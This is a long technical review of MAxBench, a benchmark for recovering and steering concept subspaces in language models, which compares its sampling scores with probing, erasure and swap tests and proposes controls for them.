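The embedding baseline scored lower than the affine methods on all four models. Appapogu and colleagues report that representations from intermediate layers work better, and suggest that steering uses a space that encodes more than which words are in the concept.

Another possible reason is a mismatch between layers. A model's activations change a great deal between its first layer and its middle layers, so a vector for "lion" from the first layer may mean little in later ones. If the researchers inserted the embeddings at the same middle-to-late layers as the other samples, the baseline would do badly even if context added nothing. Testing the average activation for the single word "lion", recorded without a sentence at the layer where it is inserted, would distinguish the two explanations.

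The embeddings scored slightly higher than DiffMean-r1 on both Gemma models and clearly higher on Qwen, even though DiffMean-r1 should have had an advantage because it uses activations from the layer where the researchers intervene. DiffMean-r1's low scores therefore seem more likely to come from the lack of an offset or the random signs than from a lack of information about the concept.

### MFA's result on Qwen

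On Qwen, MFA led the recovery methods with a score of 1.30, compared with 1.26 for pairwise difference in means. Qwen is the only model where the leading recovery method was not one of the five affine ones. MFA produced the concept much more often than pairwise difference in means (a concept score of 1.34 compared with 0.99) but followed instructions less well (1.18 compared with 1.42).

MFA's lead of 0.04 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.29, and its results elsewhere are inconsistent. On DAYS, for example, it scored 1.55 with Qwen and 0.32 with Llama. Keeping only one component could explain both scores if that component covers most of the concept in one model and little of it in the other. These results don't yet show that components learned from general text represent concepts better.

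### How much do the concepts differ?

The averages hide large differences between concepts. For PCA on Llama, the standard deviation is 0.02 on DAYS alone but 0.48 over all six concepts. The result for DAYS hardly changes depending on which day is left out, so most of the 0.48 must come from the other concepts.

If the six concepts have equal weight in the overall averages, we can work out what the other five score without DAYS:

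| Model | Prompting, DAYS | Prompting, other five | Pairwise, DAYS | Pairwise, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.80 | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.17 |

The affine method is almost as good as prompting for DAYS on the three larger models, but far behind on the other concepts. On Llama, the gap is 0.05 for DAYS and 0.58 for the rest. DAYS has only seven values, each with a short and common name, so it may be unusually easy to recover and decode. It also leaves little room for a better method to show an improvement in a comparison of curves.

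The pooling also makes it hard to tell how well the methods handle missing categories. If a split leaves out only salmon, a method can still use examples of sharks and clownfish, but if it leaves out all fish, the recovered representation has to generalize to a category with no examples. The published averages combine both kinds of split, and reporting them separately would show which methods can recover a concept from only part of its range.

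Differences between models are just as hard to explain. The affine methods score highest on Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model and the worst at predicting the right animal in the benchmark's sentences, so we would expect its activations to represent each animal least reliably. Steering may change a small model's behavior more easily, since Gemma-3-1B also followed instructions less well when steered than Gemma-3-27B and Llama did. Testing several layers and steering strengths in each model would show whether the recovered regions really differ in quality.

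### Have other researchers repeated the results?

MAxBench appeared in September 2026, and no independent group seems to have repeated it yet. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* also steered models with points from affine subspaces, but the benchmark probably grew out of that work, so the paper is not an independent check. The finding that prompting performs well has the best outside support, which comes from AxBench.

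The comparison between subspaces and single directions most needs repeating. Retesting DiffMean-r1 with only positive weights and many more than five prompts would require only new samples and responses, because the recovered directions would stay the same.

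## Does a high score show that the concept was captured?

A high MAxBench score means that steering with points from a region made the model write fluently about many values of a concept. It does not show that different points represent different values. Even if every point in an ANIMALS region only steers the model toward animals in general, the model can write about a lion in one response and a newt in another, because it can already write about many animals.

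### Where the variety might come from

Appapogu and colleagues do not discuss this objection. Set out as an argument, it goes as follows:

1. Once a model is writing about animals, it can name many of them without further guidance.
2. The diversity score depends on which animals the responses mention, not on why the model chose them.
3. A region whose points all evoke animals in general can therefore get high concept and diversity scores.
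4. So high scores do not show that the region separates lions from newts.

The benchmark's prompting baseline supports the claim about the model's own knowledge. It uses no sampled points, yet it scored 1.54, 1.52 and 1.51 for diversity on the three larger models, while the most diverse affine method on each scored 1.41, 1.47 and 1.52. On Gemma-3-1B, prompting scored only 0.90, but the isotropic baseline was as varied as the affine methods.

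The source of the variety matters for the claim that the region is where the model represents animals, but not if the goal is only to steer the model. A region that evokes animals in general would be correct only if the chosen layer held just the general idea. That seems unlikely, because the recorded activations come from just before an animal's name, which the larger models can usually predict. Most of those activations probably contain information about the specific animal, and a complete representation should include it.

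Information theory gives a way to separate the two sources of variety. Let A be the animal that a response names and S the sampled point. Then

H(A) = I(A; S) + H(A | S)

Instance diversity measures H(A), the entropy of all the animals named. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the part of this entropy that depends on the point, and H(A | S) is the part that remains when the point is fixed.

Suppose that each point in one region always produces one particular animal, and that the points together cover thirty animals equally. In a second region, every point produces one of the thirty uniformly at random. H(A) is log 30 = 3.40 for both regions, so they get the same diversity score, about 1.60 if the animals are the benchmark's own. But I(A; S) is 3.40 for the first region and zero for the second. A region is complete, in the sense of containing all the animals, only if I(A; S) is high, and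 MAxBench doesn't measure I(A; S).

### Decoding the same point and its neighbours

Steering repeatedly with the concept's mean shows how much the animals vary for that one point. To estimate H(A | S), an evaluator has to do the same with several sampled points and record which animals each one produces.

Small samples would bias this estimate. Thirty draws from thirty equally likely animals miss many of them, so the measured entropy for one point would average about 2.84 instead of 3.40. With ten such points, the evaluator would attribute about 0.5 to the choice of point even if the points made no difference. The evaluator can measure this error by shuffling the record of which response came from which point and repeating the calculation, and then subtract it.

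Even if each point reliably produces one animal, the region may not be organised by animal. The model could respond erratically to small changes, so that a point produces "lion" every time while a point right beside it produces "salmon". The evaluator should therefore also decode nearby points. The possible explanations make different predictions about how often two responses name the same animal:

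| What determines the animal | Same point twice | Two nearby points | Two distant points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the region | Often | Often | Rarely |
| The model's own knowledge | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| An erratic response to small changes | Often | Rarely | Rarely |

With thirty equally common animals, "rarely" means about 3% of the time. The responses should come from the same prompt, since a question about cooking could lead to chickens whichever point is decoded. The model also has to choose its words with some randomness, or decoding the same point twice with the same prompt would give the same text. The MAxBench paper does not state what randomness setting it used.

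The paper reports neither control. Its design uses each sampled point only once, so the existing responses can't show how much responses from the same point vary. If the researchers saved the points, they could still use these responses for a simple version of the test with nearby points. Each recovered region has 30 responses per prompt, which gives 435 pairs per prompt and 2,175 over five prompts. If a point's position affects the response, responses from nearby points should name the same animal more often than responses from distant ones. This comparison would work best at low ranks, because at rank 16 most pairs of random points are about equally far apart.

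Earlier experiments on other concepts come close to these controls. The angle swaps of Engels and colleagues and the paths of Wurgaft and colleagues show that position matters for days of the week, at least when the model is answering a question about them. The film-genre example in *From Directions to Regions* suggests the same for genres. These results don't show whether the points in an ANIMALS region represent particular animals.

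### The random-noun control

Appapogu and colleagues ran a control to check whether recovery methods return a low-dimensional shape whatever the data. They applied their multidimensional methods to their list of unrelated nouns, using sentences of the same form as for the real concepts. One sentence describes ice cubes melting on a kitchen counter and ends in "water".

Representing unrelated words should take more dimensions, so the expected result was low scores that improve with rank. Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern. Poor prediction of the nouns is unlikely to explain the low scores, because all four models predicted the nouns more accurately than the animals. Gemma-3-1B's top guess was the right word for 68.4% of the noun sentences and 46.5% of the animal sentences.

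This result is good evidence that the real concepts share something that the nouns lack. But it doesn't answer the objection about the model's knowledge, because a shared general idea is enough to pass the test. The average of many animal activations may evoke animals, while the average of "king", "rain" and "door" probably evokes nothing in particular.

The effect of rank even fits the objection fairly well. A model has no general idea of this arbitrary list, so a region can produce the nouns only if its points represent particular ones, which takes several dimensions. For the real concepts, the scores of affine methods hardly changed between rank 1 and rank 16. This may be because representing animals takes few dimensions, or because the centre of the region accounts for most of the score. The control doesn't show which explanation is right.

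On Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts scored below the random nouns. The same happened with some methods on Qwen-3.5-4B. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the tested shapes may not suit these concepts, or that the methods may have failed to recover the structure in this model.

Both explanations are possible, but they take for granted that the control and the real concepts have comparable scores. There are several reasons to doubt this:

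- **Common words.** Models often write "door", "book" or "city" without any steering. If the judge gave credit for any noun on the list, ordinary answers would raise the control's concept score. The paper includes a judge prompt for each real concept but none for the random nouns, so the grading is unclear.
- **A different scale.** If the benchmark treated the nouns as a complete list without categories, as it does the days of the week, even coverage would give a diversity score of 2, compared with about 1.60 for the thirty animals. With the other three scores at 1.6, the MAxBench score would be 1.68 for the nouns and 1.60 for the animals.
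- **Overlap.** The list of nouns includes "bird", "bus" and "train", so it is not entirely separate from ANIMALS and VEHICLES.
- **Late steering.** With so few layers left after the intervention in Gemma-3-27B, it may be harder to get the model to write "axolotl" than "door", even if both regions are in the right place.

To narrow down the cause of a low score, an evaluator could blend in real activations from the concept. If these also fail to produce it, the decoding is at fault and neither of the researchers' explanations is needed. If they do produce it, the evaluator could add small random changes to them and decode the results. This samples from the concept without assuming it has a flat shape, so a high score would point to a problem with the recovered regions.

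A better control would combine five animals, five vehicles, five countries and so on into one arbitrary list. The researchers already have sentences for all these words, and the words would be about as specific as those in the real concepts. Testing many such lists would also show how much the control's score varies by chance.

### Do unseen animals show that the region generalises?

Appapogu and colleagues also counted how many concept values in the responses were missing from the data used to recover the region. The table gives the average count for ANIMALS, from 150 responses per region.

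| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | 72 | 34 | 25 | 32 |
| Pairwise difference in means | 72 | 35 | 25 | 32 |
| MFA | 61 | 19 | 64 | 59 |
| Autoencoder features | 36 | 57 | 34 | 28 |
| DiffMean-r1 | 41 | 43 | 29 | 21 |
| ReFT-r1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

They conclude that the recovered representations can generalise beyond their training examples. They also report that unsupervised methods, particularly factor analysis and MFA, produce the most unseen values. The results support this second claim only weakly, because pairwise difference in means, which uses labels, matches factor analysis almost exactly on ANIMALS.

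The claim about generalisation is true in a limited sense. A region built from about 25 animals also produces others, so it must represent something more general than a list. But we would expect the same result if every point evoked animals in general. "Unseen" means only that the animal was missing from the recovery method's data, although it appeared many times in the language model's training text. The thirty animals in the dataset include the axolotl and the pufferfish but not the dog, cat or cow, so a model that defaults to the most familiar animals would produce a high count of unseen ones.

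The COUNTRIES results give some support for this interpretation. The list includes many of the most familiar names, such as China, France and the United States, and factor analysis produced only 26 unseen countries on Gemma-3-1B. MFA is an exception. It produced 65, perhaps because the component it selected from general text covers countries outside the list.

DiffMean-r1 provides stronger evidence because it never receives labels for individual animals. It still produced slightly more unseen animals than factor analysis on Gemma-3-27B and Llama, though the differences are within the variation between splits. On Gemma-3-1B, it produced 57% as many unseen animals as factor analysis, even though its average concept score was 38% as high. A region can apparently get a high count without having separate places for different animals.

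ReFT-r1's low count is also hard to interpret. Its average concept score on Gemma-3-1B was 0.34, compared with 1.64 for factor analysis, so it mentioned far fewer concept values of any kind. If the counts were proportional to these scores, ReFT-r1 would have produced about 15 unseen animals. It produced 6, with a standard deviation of 8, so the gap between 6 and factor analysis's 72 may mostly reflect how often each method produced any animal. Dividing each count by the total number of animals mentioned would make the comparison fairer.

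The definition of "unseen" also varies. In the main text, an animal is unseen if it is absent from the particular split, but in an appendix it must be absent from the whole dataset. If a split leaves out all fish, "salmon" is unseen by the first definition but seen by the second. This inconsistency matters because a region's ability to produce a withheld category is the most relevant kind of generalisation.

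The most useful addition to the tables would be counts for prompting and the isotropic baseline. If a prompted model also names dozens of unseen animals, the count is not evidence about the region.

The withheld animals also allow a more direct test. For a region recovered without fish, the evaluator could take real activations from just before "salmon", find the closest points in the region, and decode those points repeatedly. If salmon or other fish appear more often than when the region's centre is decoded, the region distinguishes a category it was not built from. If they appear equally often, the fish probably come from the model rather than the region.

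### Checking the score with random concepts

Researchers who explain image classifiers have faced a similar problem, because a powerful decoder can make a poor explanation look good. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) proposes testing an evaluation by checking that its scores get worse as the concepts become more random.

They study explanations made up of concept directions for each class and a weight for each concept's importance. Their own evaluation, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results to predict the class score. It has no trained parameters. They compared SURF with two earlier evaluations on an image classifier. ICE-Eval rebuilds the activation from the concepts and feeds it to the rest of the classifier. C-SHAP-Eval is Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure,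 which uses a trained network, here with about a million parameters.

The perfect explanation copies the weights of the classifier's final layer. Kumar and Ahuja then randomized the importances, and finally the directions as well. The table gives the error in the predicted class probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Evaluation | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
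|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE-Eval | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE-Eval does not detect the random importances because it does not use them. The completely random explanation scores best on C-SHAP-Eval. The trained network can presumably predict the classes from random directions, as long as they preserve enough of the original activation. A language model that fills in the animals would cause the same kind of error in MAxBench, because the decoder would supply content that the representation lacks.

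SURF succeeds partly because its formula has the same form as the classifier's final layer. It also applies only to that layer, so it can't replace MAxBench's steering test in the middle of a language model. Still, it changed the assessment of existing methods. For example, the concepts from a method called ICE reproduced the classifier's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628 over all the class probabilities. The lowest error on that task was 0.195, from a sparse autoencoder.

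MAxBench could use the same check. An evaluator would first replace only the basis with random directions of the same rank, then randomise only the offset, and finally randomise both. The score should fall each time. The isotropic baseline already resembles the random-basis version, and its high score on Gemma-3-1B suggests that MAxBench is not very sensitive to the basis on that model.

### Synthetic data with known features

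Synthetic data can supplement the known bad answer from a random control with a known good one, because researchers choose the features before generating the activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large set of such data for testing sparse autoencoders. Its standard version has 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is a weighted sum of the few active feature directions, plus a constant vector.

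About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent cannot be active together, much as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. So the data include some of the structure of a concept like ANIMALS.

No autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. The best had an average F1 of about 0.88 for detecting its matching features, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with the correct labels. One design, the matching pursuit autoencoder, reproduced the activations best but matched the true features poorly, so ranking the methods by reproduction alone would have put the wrong one first. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reproductions got better while its match with the features got worse.

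In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used this synthetic data to test the evaluations themselves. He trained 35 autoencoders and added a perfect one made from the true features, which a good evaluation should rank first. One of the evaluations, spurious correlation removal, measures how well removing features takes an unwanted association out of a classifier. At the standard setting, it scored the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it removed 500 features, its scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely the autoencoders matched the true features, so better autoencoders tended to score lower.

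Another evaluation, sparse probing, ranked the autoencoders reasonably well but distinguished poorly between good ones. At one setting, almost all had accuracies above 0.99, although their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained autoencoders on three common kinds of evaluation.

Two of the evaluations in his audit could not be checked with synthetic data, because one needs natural text and the other needs a real language model to intervene on. MAxBench needs both. A synthetic activation has no language model behind it, so a sampled point cannot be decoded into a sentence.

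*InterpBench* (2024) comes closer because it provides complete working models. Researchers trained its 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task. They then compared methods for finding circuits and found that ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing. But each model performs only one simple algorithm, and the known answer is a circuit rather than a region that contains all the values of a concept.

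### What a test with a known answer would look like for sampling

A test for MAxBench would need a model that generates output and has a concept in a known place. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. Researchers could train two small transformers to write short sentences about thirty animals in six categories, with training that controls what one chosen layer holds:

- In the "located" model, each animal has its own place in a known affine subspace at that layer, and the position determines which animal the model names.
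- In the "evoked" model, the layer holds only a signal to name an animal, and the later layers choose one at random.

Both models would name the animals equally often in normal use. The evaluator would draw points from the true region in each model and score the outputs. MAxBench's diversity score would probably be high for both, but a valid measure of completeness should be high only for the located model. The mutual information I(A; S) should distinguish the two models, and this test would show whether a realistic number of samples is enough to do so.

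The evaluator could then damage the located model's region in known ways. Removing the direction that separates fish from the other categories should lower completeness. Adding a direction that makes the model write about vehicles should lower exclusivity, and moving the offset away from the animals should lower the concept score. The true region should always score above the damaged versions. If it doesn't, the problem is in the sampling rule, the decoding or the score, and the evaluator can examine each separately. The vocabulary is small enough for a program to read the animals directly from the output, so errors by an LLM judge would not affect the result.

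Tests on small models would miss much of the difficulty, because small models lack the broad knowledge that makes the objection serious. Researchers could instead fine-tune a full-sized language model on thirty invented animals, again controlling where one layer stores them. The model would still know thousands of real animals. If points from the true region produced dogs and cats instead of the invented names, its general knowledge would be overriding the representation.

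## How do probing, erasure and swap tests judge the same representations?

Probing, erasure and swap tests start from activations a model has already produced, so they can detect faults that random sampling misses. Probing trains a classifier to predict a concept from the recovered region. Erasure removes the region from each activation and checks what a classifier can still predict. A swap test copies the region's part of one activation into another and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Unlike sampling, none of the three checks where the region is centred.

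### Four measures from two classifiers

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, combine probing and erasure. They take two concepts, such as gender and profession, and a subspace recovered for one of them. They then train classifiers for both concepts on the part of each activation inside the subspace and on the part that remains after they remove it. For a gender subspace, the four measures are:

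- **Retention** is the accuracy for gender inside the subspace. Ideally it equals the accuracy on the whole activation.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy for gender outside the subspace. Ideally it is no better than always guessing the more common gender.
- **Purity** is the error rate for profession inside the subspace. Ideally it is as high as the error rate from always guessing the most common profession.
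- **Interference** is the error rate for profession outside the subspace. Ideally it is no higher than on the whole activation, because erasing gender should leave profession intact.

Retention and leakage together test whether the subspace contains all the information about gender. Purity and interference test whether it is separate from profession.

The researchers applied the measures to the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, which covered two genders and 28 professions. They also used HuBERT, a speech model, to study 39 speech sounds and 40 speakers. They used separate data to find each subspace, train the classifiers and test them.

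The comparison covers five ways of finding a subspace. Logistic regression trains a linear classifier whose weights span the subspace. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also finds directions that separate the values, but it models how much activations vary within each value. Centroid PCA uses the average activation for each value, and the covariance method uses the covariance between activations and labels. LEACE, an erasure method from 2023, adds a step to the covariance method that adjusts for how much activations vary in each direction. The table gives retention and leakage as percentages.

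| Method | Gender, retention | Gender, leakage | Sounds, retention | Sounds, leakage | Speakers, retention | Speakers, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal value | 99.1 | 53.5 | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 |
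| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 |

### Why a good classifier leaves so much behind

Logistic regression and LDA have high retention for gender, but removing the subspaces they find barely reduces how well a new classifier can predict gender. To see how this can happen, suppose each activation consists of two numbers that both average 2 for women and −2 for men. Within each gender, they vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 2.

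The best linear classifier gives the first number four times as much weight as the second, because it is less noisy, and is right 98.7% of the time. If we remove the classifier's direction, the averages for women and men still differ along the remaining direction, and a new classifier is right 77% of the time. If we instead remove the direction that joins the two averages, they no longer differ, and accuracy falls to 50%. However, reading gender along that direction is right 96.3% of the time, less often than the best classifier.

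LEACE combines the advantages of both methods by measuring gender with the classifier's weights and removing it along the direction that joins the averages. In this example, its retention is 98.7% and its leakage is 50%. The real results follow the same pattern, with LEACE's retention within 0.1 points of LDA's for all three concepts and its leakage equal to that of the covariance method.

By their definitions, LEACE and the covariance method return the same subspace and differ only in how they assign an activation to a point in it. Sampling points from the subspace would therefore not distinguish the two methods, although retention for speakers is 48.9% with LEACE and 18.0% with the covariance method. Retention depends on how activations are assigned to points in the subspace, just as a sampling score depends on how points are drawn from it.

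### LEACE on new data, and subspaces that are not unique

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the data used to fit LEACE. This guarantee did not extend to new data, where leakage was above the ideal value by 5 points for gender, 22 for speech sounds and 52 for speakers.

The speaker test was especially hard because nobody in the data used to find the subspace appeared in the data used to train and test the classifiers. When Naowarat and colleagues used the same people's speech to find the subspace and train the classifier, leakage was ideal. When they used 1,172 other speakers to find the subspace and kept it at 40 dimensions, leakage fell only to 39.7%. Expanding the subspace to 700 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions reduced leakage to 3.7%, but the error rate for speech sounds inside it fell from 89.0% to 13.9% because such a large subspace also contained most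 of the information about which sound the speaker was making.

A concept like ANIMALS has more values than anyone is likely to collect. A subspace can separate the animals in a dataset well and still contain too little information to separate new ones.

The gender results show that a concept subspace need not be unique. A classifier can read gender with 99.3% accuracy inside the logistic regression subspace and 98.7% outside it. The LEACE subspace is different but has equally high retention. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that representations can hold redundant information, so a finding about the shape of one high-retention subspace may not apply to another. They recommend checking leakage before drawing conclusions about a concept's structure.

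How well two concepts separate can also depend on which concept's subspace is tested. LEACE's gender subspace had ideal purity, and erasing it raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. But a classifier could predict gender from LEACE's profession subspace with 73.4% accuracy, and erasing that subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The gender subspace is a single direction with little room for information about 28 professions, while the profession subspace can easily include gender. Some overlap may be unavoidable if the two concepts are related in the biographies.

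Good purity and interference mean little without good retention. A random direction also had ideal purity and interference for gender, because it contained little information about anything.

### Copying a city's continent but not its language

A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Swap tests address this by changing the activation and checking how the model's answer changes. In *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the model completes a prompt about which continent Paris is in, but part of its activation comes from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part represents the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. If it represents only the continent, the same swap should not change the answer about which language people speak in Paris.

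The swap is the same operation as patching, applied to all k directions of a subspace with basis L instead of one:

h′ = h_Paris + LLᵀ(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

The copied part and the rest of the activation both come from real text, so the evaluator does not need to choose a σ, but the combination may be one that no text produces.

RAVEL's cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the right value. Its isolation score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, and its overall score is the average of the two. The tests cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

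In Llama 2 7B, PCA scored 39.5% on entities held out from training, sparse autoencoders scored 48.6%, and an adversarial probe scored 48.8%. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains its directions to make swaps succeed, scored 56.5%. A version that also trains the directions to leave other attributes unchanged scored 60.1%, or 65.6% when the entities had appeared in training but the prompts were new.

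These scores are less impressive than they look. An intervention that does nothing scores about 50%, because it never changes the target attribute but always preserves the others. PCA and autoencoders scored lower than that, and the best method scored only 10 to 16 points higher. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) avoids this problem by taking the harmonic mean of two similar quantities, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of score for newer methods.

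Larger features generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores. The best method achieved high scores with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 of Llama 2 7B's 4,096. The largest subspaces in MAxBench have 16 dimensions, so they might be too small to change a value reliably in a test like RAVEL.

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself represents them together. Perfect exclusivity may be impossible for such concepts, however good the recovery method is.

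### From facts about cities to steps in a calculation

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extend swap tests to the intermediate steps of a task. They write down an algorithm the model might use. For 17 + 25, one step would be to carry the one. If they replace that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. They then make the same swap in the model by taking its activations on 30 + 47 in the region proposed for the carry and copying them into its run on 17 + 25. The score is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

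In multiple-choice questions, the proposed intermediate step is the position of the correct option. If the researchers copy that position from a question with different option letters, the model should choose the letter at that position in the original question, not the letter from the other question. This test distinguishes a region that encodes the position from one that encodes the answer itself.

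The table shows results for the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages. For every method except DAS and the whole activation, the researchers also trained a mask to select which features to swap. "Neurons" are the individual numbers in an activation.

| Features swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Option position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 61 | 66 | 93 | 66 |
| Neurons | 69 | 61 | 59 | 66 | 64 |
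| PCA | 78 | 57 | 53 | 76 | 61 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73 | 55 | 53 | 66 | 60 |
| Whole activation | 61 | 53 | 58 | 69 | 46 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best overall and that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the same kind of swap that the test uses. Its lead is large for the option's position but small for several other variables. As in RAVEL, an intervention that does nothing would score about 50% on the three city attributes, because half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

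The evidence for a carry is weak in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. The models may not use this step, or they may represent it in a form that these mostly linear methods can't recover. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from later benchmark entries that used non-linear functions.

### Features that look separate but still interfere

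Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that each seem to represent one concept also change only that concept. They generated 382,884 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly pairs of concepts were correlated. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

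In tests that only read the activations, most features responded to just one concept. A concept was usually spread over many features, and classifiers kept improving until they could use at least ten features. Each classifier on the models' own activations could identify its concept but performed at chance on the others, so the concepts were separable.

The researchers then steered with one feature per concept and used classifiers at the last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They defined selectivity as the size of the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in unrelated concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one setting. The dataset has eleven concept values, and seven to nine of them are unrelated to any given target, so at a selectivity of 0.25 each unrelated value changes about half as much as the target, on average.

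The effect of steering with two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1. This means the features do not interact, but they may still not be selective. For example, if a tense feature raised the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1 and a sentiment feature raised them by 3, steering with both would raise them by 4, even though the tense feature was changing sentiment.

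This is good evidence that reading tests cannot replace steering tests, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose features for steering by their estimated effect on the output rather than by how well they matched the concept, so the two tests did not always judge the same features. They also usually set the steered feature to five times its highest value in the training data, which could cause interference that would not occur at normal strengths.

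### Which test detects which fault?

The table applies the tests to six faults that an ANIMALS region could have. The entries follow from how the tests work and are not experimental results. "Sampling" means the concept and diversity scores in MAxBench. "Probing" and "erasure" use classifiers, as in the framework of Naowarat and colleagues.

| Fault | Probing | Erasure | Swap | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
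| Some animals are missing | Yes, with examples of them | Yes, with examples of them | Yes, with examples of them | Yes, unless the model supplies them |
| The region contains extra concepts | Yes, through purity | Partly, through interference | Yes, through isolation | Only if they displace animals |
| The centre is wrong | No | No | No | Yes |
| The information is present but unused | No | No | Yes | Partly |
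| Points evoke animals but not particular ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A second copy lies outside the region | No | Yes | Partly | No |

Sampling can reveal that fish are missing from a recovered representation using only a list of categories, while the other tests need labelled activations for fish. With those activations, though, probing can be more sensitive. If a classifier is right 90% of the time for 25 animals but can only guess which of the five fish is present, retention is 78% instead of 90%. In the earlier example, losing all the fish lowered the MAxBench score by only 0.03. Sampling can also fail to detect the loss completely if the model adds fish from its general knowledge.

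**Extra concepts.** In the earlier example, the region also determines whether the model writes "lion" or "lions", but the concept score stays perfect. A classifier inside the region could tell singular from plural, which would lower purity. A swap from a sentence about several newts would change the number as well as the animal, which would lower isolation. Interference is a less reliable test for extra concepts, because erasing the region does no damage if the model also stores number elsewhere.

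Purity and isolation detect only the extra concepts that the evaluator thinks to test for. But a reader of sampled text might notice that the responses keep mentioning rivers even if nobody planned to test for them.

**A wrong centre.** If we measure both activations in a swap from an offset b, the change is

LLᵀ[(h_A − b) − (h_B − b)] = LLᵀ(h_A − h_B)

The offset cancels in the swap, so the result is the same wherever the region is centred. The offset does not affect probing or erasure either, so only sampling can reveal that the centre is far from any animal.

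A classifier can read information that later layers don't use. Swapping this information leaves the answer unchanged, so the cause score is low. Sampling detects the fault if the whole region has no effect. But if only the basis directions are unused, every point in the region has the same effect as the centre, so the points can still score well if the centre evokes animals.

**Points that only evoke animals.** The previous section described this as the main weakness of sampling scores. If a region distinguishes animals from other subjects but not lions from newts, a classifier inside the region cannot identify the animal. The information that identifies it remains outside the region, so leakage is high, and a swap from "newt" to "lion" doesn't change which animal the model names.

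If the model stores a second copy of the animal outside the tested region, erasure can detect it because a classifier can still read the animal after the evaluator removes the region. In a swap, the copy keeps its old value and may prevent the answer from changing, which lowers the cause score. However, the score could also be low because the model doesn't use the region. Sampling cannot detect the copy if the region produces animals on its own.

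### No direct comparison found

A search found no study that applied both sampling and any of the other tests to the same recovered regions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* comes closest. It combines reading tests with steering, but it steers with chosen features instead of sampled points and measures the effect with classifiers instead of from generated text.

Results across studies give some indication that the tests would disagree. Pairwise difference in means in MAxBench finds the same subspace as the covariance method, apart from limits on rank, and MAxBench's linear probe resembles logistic regression. The two methods scored similarly in Appapogu and colleagues' results, but Naowarat and colleagues found much higher leakage for logistic regression. PCA was among the best methods in MAxBench but had the lowest score in RAVEL. The studies used different models and concepts, so these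 differences can't be attributed to the tests alone.

The MAxBench data would allow a direct comparison with little extra work. The researchers could divide their sentences for each animal into separate sets for finding the region, training a classifier and testing it. The sentences also suit a swap test, because each one stops just before the animal's name. An evaluator could copy a region's coordinates from a sentence about a newt into the sentence about the king of the beasts, then check whether the model's next word changes from "lion" to "newt". The evaluator could also test isolation by adding plural versions of the sentences and checking whether the swap changes the animal without changing the number.
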